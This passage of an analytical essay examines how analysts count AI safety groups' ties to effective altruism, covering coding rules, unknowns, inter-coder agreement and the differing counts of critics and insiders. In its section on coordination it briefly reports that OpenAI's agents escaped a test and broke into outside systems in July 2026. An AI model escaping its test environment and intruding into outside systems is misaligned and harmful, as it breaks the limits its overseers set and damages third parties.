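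| Plus participation | 7 | 2 |
| Plus earlier work | 8 | 1 |
| Plus founding grant | 8 | 0 |
| Plus self-identification | 8 | 0 |

Adding a criterion to an "any" rule can only add organisations to the count, while adding one to an "all" rule can only remove them. Under the "any" rule, LISA counts because of Kidd's participation and Transluce because of Steinhardt's earlier work. With all five criteria, a critic could use the "any" rule to report 80%, and a defender could use the "all" rule to report 0% from the same codes.

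The 0% is particularly misleading, because MATS meets three of the criteria and is "unknown" on the other two. It may meet all five.

Seven of the ten organisations (70%) meet at least two criteria. Apart, Apollo, FAR.AI and Redwood do so only because a founding grant meets both funding criteria, so one payment counts twice. If the two funding criteria count as one, only METR, MATS and LISA still pass, and the share drops to 30% on the same evidence.

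### Counting founders and staff instead

The sample has seven named founders, because Kidd, Smith and Thomas each started two of the organisations. For the two funding criteria, a founder counts below if an organisation they co-founded meets the criterion. The staff column weights each organisation by its headcount in McAleese's table, and the headcounts total 188.

| Criterion | Organisations (10) | Named founders (7) | Staff (188) |
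|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Participation | 30% | 29% | 32% |
| Earlier work | 30% | 29% | 24% |
| Founding grant | 40% | 29% | 45% |
| Any grant ever | 60% | 71% | 72% |

The figures for participation are similar but differ in who is counted. Three organisations have a "yes", but only two founders do, Barnes and Kidd. Smith likewise accounts for two of the three organisations with a "yes" for earlier work. Reporting the organisations as three separate examples of the movement's influence would count one man's career twice.

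The founder column also depends on what counts as a founder's grant. Including Steinhardt's laboratory grant would raise the "any grant ever" share from five of the seven founders to six, or 86%. The column leaves out the founders of Apart, FAR.AI and LawZero, and coding them could change every figure.

Staff shares are sensitive to the largest entry. McAleese lists Apart twice, once with 40 staff and once with 10. Using the smaller number would lower the founding-grant share from 45% to 34% without any change in anyone's links to effective altruism.

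### How unknowns widen the range

Unknowns set limits on how much a count can establish. The lowest possible share treats every unknown as "no", and the highest treats every unknown as "yes":

lowest share = yes ÷ total

highest share = (yes + unknown) ÷ total

Suppose that three of ten organisations meet a criterion, two don't, and five are unknown. The true share that meets it is between 30% and 80%. An analyst who counts the unknowns as "no" reports 30%, and readers can't tell that half the cases are unresolved.

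The real sample is worse because it has no "no" codes, so the highest possible share is always 100%. The range is 60–100% for any grant ever, 40–100% for a founding grant and 0–100% for self-identification. The shares in the tables above are therefore minimums if the "yes" codes are correct.

Adding more organisations wouldn't narrow these ranges if the same proportion were unknown. Narrowing them would take more research on the existing ten, and emailing a few founders might help more than doubling the sample would.

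### Measuring agreement between two coders

Several of the codes could reasonably have been different, so a careful study would have two people code the same organisations separately. Comparing only their final percentages can hide disagreements.

Suppose Anna and Ben both code the ten organisations for earlier work. Anna counts advisers, so she writes "yes" for MATS, LISA and Transluce. Ben doesn't, but he treats Barnes's student society as an institution of the movement, so he writes "yes" for MATS, LISA and METR. Both report 30%, but they disagree about Transluce and METR.

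Anna and Ben agree on eight organisations out of ten, but some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often Anna and Ben would agree if each assigned the same number of "yes" codes at random. Each writes "yes" for 30% of organisations and "unknown" for 70%. By chance, they would agree on "yes" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and on "unknown" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so Anna and Ben are roughly halfway between.

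For self-identification, Anna insists on a founder's own words and writes "unknown" for all ten organisations. Ben accepts the third-person biographies of Barnes and Kidd, and writes "yes" for METR, MATS and LISA. They agree on the other seven, but because Anna never writes "yes", chance alone would also produce 70% agreement, so kappa is 0. When nearly every code is the same, high raw agreement is weak evidence that two people are applying the same rule. Reporting both raw agreement and kappa would show this.

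The coders could then write down whether advisers and third-person biographies count, and code everything again. Kappa would probably rise, which would show that the rule had become clearer but not that it was correct. Anna and Ben could agree perfectly on a wrong rule, such as one that counts every organisation with a Berkeley office as EA-linked.

### Why nobody can correct for the errors

Medical researchers can often correct a count made with an imperfect test. They compare the test with a more reliable diagnosis to find its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. They can then estimate the true share:

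true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same correction, applied to the 60% of organisations that have received a grant, depends heavily on how accurate the grant criterion is assumed to be. Leaving the unknowns aside, if the criterion identifies 90% of the organisations that are truly EA-linked and correctly excludes 60% of the rest, the corrected share is 40%. If it identifies 70% of the linked organisations and excludes 90% of the others, the corrected share is 83%.

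An analyst can't check which of these estimates is right, because there is no set of organisations whose true status everyone accepts. Someone who defines an EA-linked organisation as one whose founder identifies with the movement would treat many grants as false positives, while someone who defines it as one that exists because of the movement's money would treat a funded founder's denial as a false negative. More data about grants won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what "EA-linked" means.

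Statisticians can estimate error rates without knowing the right answers by comparing the results of several imperfect tests. The simplest versions of these methods assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. That assumption fails here, because every founding grant also counts as a grant, and a job at a movement institution makes a conference talk more likely. The methods also assume that all the tests measure the same hidden fact.

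An analyst could correct errors in a single, narrow criterion, such as whether Smith worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, because the question has a true answer that the Centre's employment records could confirm. The analyst could check a random sample of these codes, estimate how often they were wrong and adjust the share of founders who had worked there. The corrected share would still measure only past employment at the Centre, not whether founders were "EA-linked" in some deeper sense.

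### What a published count should disclose

A reader needs five pieces of information to check a percentage or compare it with another. For the 60% figure, they would be:

- Population: the ten largest independent technical nonprofits by staff in McAleese's 2025 tables, with each organisation counted once. MIRI is out because its technical work had closed, and Epoch AI is out because the ranking uses only technical staff.
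- Criterion: at least one grant to the organisation itself from Coefficient Giving, Effective Altruism Funds or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including grants that the funder recommended to other donors.
- Date: the list is from September 2025, and the latest grant record cited above is from October 2026. Sources need dates as well. In her forum appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, but METR now says it can't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies.
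- Treatment of unknowns: four of the ten are unknown and count as "no", so the possible range is 60–100%.
- Sources: the funder's or recipient's own pages support the codes for METR, Apollo and FAR.AI. The codes for Apart, MATS and Redwood rely on Longterm Wiki, and the MATS entry failed that site's source check. The search was more thorough for METR than for LawZero, whose donors it didn't cover.

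## Why critics and insiders reach different totals

Few people who argue about effective altruism's share of AI safety publish a count. Most classify one company or a handful of people and leave readers to generalise. They rarely state whom they considered, what they counted as a link to effective altruism, or what date the classification applies to, and differences in these choices explain much of the disagreement.

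### The *Stanford Review* investigation

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), the *Stanford Review* accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Much of the argument concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI gave the letter organisational support. Wang tied Guidelight to effective altruism through its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, and Encode through its funders.

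Wang looks at two organisations, chosen because they helped with one letter, and counts any direct or indirect tie to effective altruism. The dates run from 2015 to 2026.

The evidence about Hedley is the strongest. His EA Forum account dates from 2015, and he spoke at the 2016 EA Global conference in San Francisco. The forum's page for the talk lists the speaker as Michael Page, so an analyst has to check that this is the same man. It almost certainly is, because CSET's *Michael Page*, a biography from a research centre at Georgetown University, and The Org's *Page Hedley* both mention a Cornell law degree, a fellowship at the centre and a job as policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. The talk is better evidence than most because Page spoke about why effective altruism is intellectually hard and why people should embrace that. An outside expert would have had little reason to choose that subject.

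Wang also cites two of Hedley's employers. One is Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley worked from April 2024 to April 2025, as director of its AI programme according to The Org. Whether this counts as a job in the movement depends on how the analyst classifies Longview. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. However, that fund opened and collapsed in 2022, before Hedley joined Longview.

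The other employer is the Forecasting Research Institute, which has its own EA Forum account and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang says Hedley is now a senior adviser there, but The Org dates his time as chief executive and senior adviser to 2022–23. The account and funding are facts about the institute, not Hedley. A grant to an individual is more informative, such as the $52,500 Open Philanthropy recommended for Page to work on short projects while he explored career options after leaving CSET.

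The account and the talk are enough to code Hedley as "yes" for "ever linked", but they don't establish whether he considered himself an effective altruist ten years later, when Guidelight supported the letter.

The evidence linking Adler to effective altruism is much weaker. Wang writes that Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". But the institute's *Steven Adler* profiles him as one of its fellows, which suggests that he took part in a programme there and wasn't on the staff. In it, Adler describes himself as an AI safety researcher who spent four years at OpenAI, and doesn't mention effective altruism.

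Crawford's own statements contradict Wang's description of him. He is a leading advocate of progress studies, a field that looks for the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress. Causey, in *All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies*, asked him whether the field had become too closely associated with rationalists and effective altruists. Crawford answered that he had become interested in progress when he knew "nothing about EA", and that the progress community had its own identity, though it partly overlapped with the others. In a discussion with effective altruists, he wrote that he wasn't an altruist at all and described his philosophy as a kind of enlightened egoism. Although he is cited as a link in a campaign for a slowdown, he doubted that slowing down would reduce catastrophic risks and thought that speeding up might be the best way to reduce them.

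Crawford does have contact with the movement. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, he and Collier discussed effective altruism and progress studies as two social movements, which Collier traced to the same mix of Californian technologists and economists. An analyst might call Crawford EA-adjacent because of conversations like this one, but to call him an effective altruist, Wang would need evidence that Crawford had changed his mind.

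Wang's other evidence about Adler is a donation to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political action committee. The PAC gets most of its money from Public First, a nonprofit funded mostly by Anthropic. The donation suggests that Adler and Anthropic share some political aims, but it connects him to effective altruism only if Anthropic is an effective altruist organisation, which is disputed. Adler has a more direct tie to AI safety, since MATS's *Steven Adler* lists him as a mentor, but mentoring researchers in the field doesn't make someone an effective altruist. The right code for him on self-identification, participation and earlier work is "unknown".

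Wang links Encode to effective altruism through two of its funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode's *Donate* page lists seven funders, among them that fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also the Heising-Simons Foundation, America's Promise Alliance and Archewell, the foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Encode therefore meets the "any grant ever" rule, but the list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether EA funders supplied 5% of its income or 80%. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, though it has accepted donations from those companies' ordinary employees.

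### Anthropic and the Amodeis

According to Curi and Caputo, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House wrote the memo that circulated there in September 2026. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser called their ties, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot".

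The group in question here is the people who built the effective altruism movement in its early years, not the founders of AI safety organisations. Amodei joined early, as the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, but signing it did not make him one of the movement's builders. His technical advice to Open Philanthropy comes closer, though advising a funder on AI still differs from setting up or running the movement's institutions. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly tying any of them to Amodei, so the list is not evidence of Amodei's beliefs.

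Journalists have described Amodei's position in different ways. Curi and Caputo report that he has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. The AFP story published by eNCA describes him as distancing himself from the movement, but its photo caption says he denies "any link" to it. Someone can have many links to a movement without being a member, so a critic could use a single old pledge to refute the denial in the caption, but not the one he gave in interviews.

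Émile Torres, who helped to coin the acronym TESCREAL, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), on the grounds that Dario Amodei "was among the very first EAs". Torres classifies the whole company by one founder's early membership, using evidence from around 2010, more than a decade before Anthropic existed.

Even if Torres is right about Amodei, the conclusion follows only if one early member among seven founders is enough. That rule is even easier to satisfy with seven founders than with the four in the earlier example. If each founder has the same 30% chance, 92% of companies with seven founders would pass (1 − 0.7⁷). Torres could argue instead from Anthropic's staff, investors or culture, but that would be a different criterion and would require different evidence.

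Torres also predicted that Anthropic's share sale would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. That depends on what shareholders do with their money, and they could give it to EA causes whether or not the company is an EA organisation.

Torres's own history is a reason to be careful with old evidence. When a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, Torres strongly disagreed, but mostly agreed a few months later. Someone classified by their opinions in 2010 has had many years to change their mind.

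### Insiders who count high

An insider has made one of the highest estimates. In the EA Forum discussion of Koehler's 2025 essay about 80,000 Hours, one user claimed that the "vast majority" of people doing top-tier work in AI safety were roughly effective altruists. The user knew that some of them wouldn't identify that way, but didn't think this was particularly relevant. The user judged them by a set of values that included altruism, impartiality, ambition, concern for the scale of a problem and willingness to take strange ideas seriously.

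This criterion is broader than the *Stanford Review*'s in one way, because a founder could meet it without an account, a talk, a job or a grant. The user named thirteen people who had posted or commented on the forum and seemed at least EA-adjacent. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded his institute eleven years before effective altruism was named. The user admitted knowing many effective altruists, which could bias the estimate, and said the claim about the "vast majority" was hard to justify.

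Another user objected that the people who shape AI most are those who build models at the leading companies, and would not say that "almost all" of them had these values. The user cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had publicly split with the movement. The two users could both be right, because the first meant the people who contribute most to making AI go well, while the second meant the people with the most influence over AI, whether that influence is good or bad.

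A third user, whose point about boundaries came up earlier, said the movement's values are to be expected at institutes devoted to preventing "AI doom" because the movement encourages people to take those jobs. People with a more general interest in AI can find well-paid work where no interviewer examines their values. A wider definition of safety might include defence companies that think winning the arms race is the safest course, and few effective altruists would work there.

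Two judges who classify everyone correctly could still reach very different totals if they disagree about which work is "top-tier". Suppose that 80 of 200 people in AI safety (40%) have the values the first user described. A judge who shares those values picks the 40 best researchers, and 30 of them (75%) have the values. A judge who cares about influence on commercial products picks a different 40, of whom only 8 (20%) have them.

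### Safety advocates who set themselves apart

Some people who fear advanced AI don't want to be grouped with effective altruists. In *AI Frontiers*, an online magazine, Williams argued that the movement was too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

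Williams looks at people who want to restrain AI, as of November 2026, and classifies them by their attitude to AI companies and to handing the future to machines. This divides a group that other critics treat as one. Under Rao's definition of the "EA formation", which includes AI safety, both Williams and Hendrycks could belong to it while criticising effective altruism. Hendrycks would also count under a test based on fear of extinction. Neither would count under a test based on self-description unless they called themselves effective altruists.

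Other people have left more quietly. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Many of them think the movement's ideas led them to the right problem and have now served their purpose. They want to build organisations and political alliances too large to be tied to a niche ideology. As they leave, a count based on current self-identification would fall, but one based on links at founding would not.

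### What people gain from a broad or narrow count

It would be natural to assume that critics count high and insiders count low. The classifications above only partly fit that pattern:

| Classified by | Population | Criterion | Period of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Two nonprofits behind a letter | Any tie, direct or indirect | 2015–2026 | Both linked |
| The memo's author | The movement's builders | Early involvement and family ties | The movement's early years | Includes the Amodeis |
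| Torres | Anthropic | One founder's early membership | Around 2010 | "Basically" an EA organisation |
| First forum user | People doing top-tier safety work | Values | Around 2025 | "Vast majority" linked |
| Second forum user | People at leading AI companies | Values | Around 2025 | Not "almost all" linked |
| Williams | People who want to restrain AI | Attitude to AI companies and handover | 2026 | Humanists are a separate group |

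The first forum user gave a very high share while defending the movement's values. Williams, a critic, needs a narrower count, because if everyone who worried about AI were an effective altruist, there would be no humanists to take over. Each person's stake in the result predicts these counts somewhat better than whether they support or criticize the movement.

People who build the movement gain from a broad count because it gives them credit. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can told AFP that effective altruism is now large enough to be "actually really influencing the world". Nadav Brandes, the geneticist who attended EA Global, said in the same eNCA story that without the movement's "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. A recruiter can use that record to attract people to other problems. MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that bringing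 people into some of the more neglected areas would be among the movement's biggest wins.

Founders usually gain from a narrow count, particularly when officials are attacking effective altruism and the founder needs customers or political allies. MacAskill thinks much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed. Olvera observed in October 2026 that much of it wasn't speaking up while the administration was singling it out. This silence leaves more unknown cases in any count based on self-description.

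Opponents of AI regulation gain from a broad count because it makes separate groups look coordinated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were calling the AI safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. That accusation sounds more plausible if most safety groups belong to one movement whose best-known donors invested in the company. Anthropic answered that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

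Critics on the left use a broad count differently. Jacobin argued that the movement's spending shows its moral concern increasingly stops at other effective altruists. For that to be true, most of the recipients have to be effective altruists. If many funded AI safety researchers aren't, the grants are ordinary philanthropy, even if they were badly chosen.

A careless definition can also inflate a count unintentionally. The summary of *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), a report by the news site Semafor, describes effective altruists as people who focus on reducing harm from AI. Taken literally, this definition would include nearly every AI safety founder and exclude someone who works on distributing malaria nets.

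These motives are a reason to check a classification, not to reject it. Wang was writing for an article meant to expose a network, and was right that Hedley had taken part in the movement but apparently wrong about Crawford. The same person can also have conflicting incentives. A movement builder might want credit for Anthropic's safety research but not blame for its part in the race to build powerful AI. The first forum user was consistent, adding that some people who were effective altruists by the same definition were making the risk from AI much worse.

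### Common origin, common belief and coordinated action

People cite a high share of EA-linked founders as evidence that the founders came from the same community, hold the same beliefs, or are acting together. These are separate claims, and any one can be true without the others. For example, founders from the same community may hold different beliefs and work independently.

A common origin is the easiest of the three to support with a count, provided the links predate each founder's organisation. But a link alone doesn't show that effective altruism made a difference. To show that, researchers would need founders' accounts of how they came to the subject, preferably given at the time, and some evidence of what they would have done otherwise. They would also need the same evidence for other routes, such as the rationalist community or a machine learning department. Otherwise, a founder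 who took part in all three could appear in three histories as proof of three origins.

To show that founders share beliefs, researchers would have to ask them specific questions about what they think now. The more useful questions would be ones that people in the field disagree about, such as whether governments should halt the training of more powerful models and whether safety researchers should work at AI companies. Asking whether AI is dangerous would reveal little, because nearly all founders would agree. The first forum user classified the vast majority of top-tier people as effective altruists, but noted that many of those on the list were pursuing at least somewhat conflicting agendas.

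Showing that people coordinated requires evidence of what they did together, such as messages, meeting notes, shared drafts or grant conditions. Wang relies partly on timing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced AI legislation, and the employees' letter followed on 28 July. Wang notes that both congressmen had accepted political donations from Anthropic.

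An incident that serious could easily have prompted all these people to act within a week without a shared plan. Lieu cited it in his press release. But collecting 1,300 signatures in seven days would be quick, so somebody may have started earlier. A June draft of the letter would support the claim that the effort was premeditated, although people can plan a letter without expecting a particular incident. A first draft from 22 July would be evidence against premeditation.

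The letter openly credited Guidelight and Encode with organisational support, so some coordination isn't in dispute. Helping people to organise a letter is normal work for an advocacy group. Wang's larger claim is that effective altruists used the letter and the incident to gain influence over the debate about AI safety. To support it, Wang would need evidence of who made the decisions and whether they were acting together as members of the movement, which a list of their past employers can't provide.

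Everyone involved can also have a link without any coordination. In the earlier invented example, where a fifth of the field is EA-linked and each person has ten independent contacts, 89% of people have at least one indirect link. An investigator who looked at Hedley, Adler and a leader of Encode would then find a link for all three about 71% of the time, even if they had not coordinated. If coordination would make such links certain, a reader who had thought there was a 20% chance that the three coordinated should raise that to only 26% after learning of the links. Direct evidence, such as an email setting out a plan, could raise it far more.

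The search could also miss coordination between people with no ties to the movement. Curi and Caputo report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development after the hacking incidents. Counting their links to effective altruism wouldn't show whether they had agreed on this beforehand or reached the same view separately.

### Concern beyond the movement

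In response to all these classifications, many people say that concern about AI now extends far beyond effective altruism. In a *Politico* poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If the sample was representative, that is more than 150 million adults, most of whom have probably never met an effective altruist. Both parties in Congress have also become concerned about AI safety. The movement has critics outside the Trump administration too, including a Democratic donor invested in an AI company, who told Axios that effective altruists' statements about AI safety were "bullshit".

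This is a good reply to anyone who infers a link from a founder's fear of AI, because that fear is now too common to identify members of a small group. It is a weaker reply to the claim about origins. Environmentalism, for example, has millions of supporters today, but historians can still ask whether a few people founded its first organisations. Brandes makes a similar point from inside the movement in his remark about pioneers, and a critic could agree with him while regretting the result.

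A critic might also argue that the public is worried about AI because effective altruists paid for campaigns to alarm people. That would explain both the early organisations and the polls. Researchers could test this by comparing changes in opinion with the dates and locations of the campaigns, and with events such as the hacking incidents of 2026. One complication, according to Nolan and Forlini, is that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism, so the attacks may have spread some of the concern they were meant to discredit.
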